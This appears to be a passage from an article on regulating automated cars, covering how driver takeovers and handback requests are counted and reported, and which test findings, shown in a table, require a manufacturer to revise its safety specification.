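One objection to the new definition follows from the difference between functional and nominal safety. If a car drives too fast into fog with every part working, and a test driver prevents a crash by braking, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. When a driver takes over as a precaution, nobody can know for certain what the car would have done next. The company classifies its own events, at least at first, and has a reason to choose the harmless category. The department can request information about specific incidents,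 but only those it has heard of.

California was right to drop a figure that counted a well-timed handback against the company, because a timely request followed by a prompt takeover is not a system failure. But neither report is enough to judge handbacks. A regulator would need the number of requests, their causes and the share that drivers answered in time.

### Which findings reopen the specification

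If a test fails because the car broke a requirement, engineers repair the car. If the car met every requirement and somebody was still in danger, or if an assumption turned out to be false, the author has to revise the specification.

| Finding | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| More than 15 of the first 1,000 requests go unanswered, although the safety case assumes 1% | Operator's duties and time budget |
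| Needless requests exceed their ceiling at every workable threshold | The trigger, or the choice of sensor |
| A driver had to intervene, but no trigger applied | The list of triggers |
| Cars stop in running lanes more often than the safety case assumes | Fallback and operating conditions |
| Owners wear headsets that the trials never included | Permitted activities, and the evidence for them |
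| A supplier changes the camera, the brakes or the software | Every calculation that uses the changed part |

The figure of 15 allows for chance. If the true rate were 1%, the company would expect ten unanswered requests in 1,000 and would see more than 15 less than 5% of the time.

Manufacturers should respond to the worst events without waiting to establish how often they happen. In the spring, SAE proposed that the UN guidance treat a performance problem in service as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, GlobalAutoRegs reports. That is reasonable for needless handback requests, but if one car moves off with a person underneath it, the manufacturer should reopen the fallback requirement that day.
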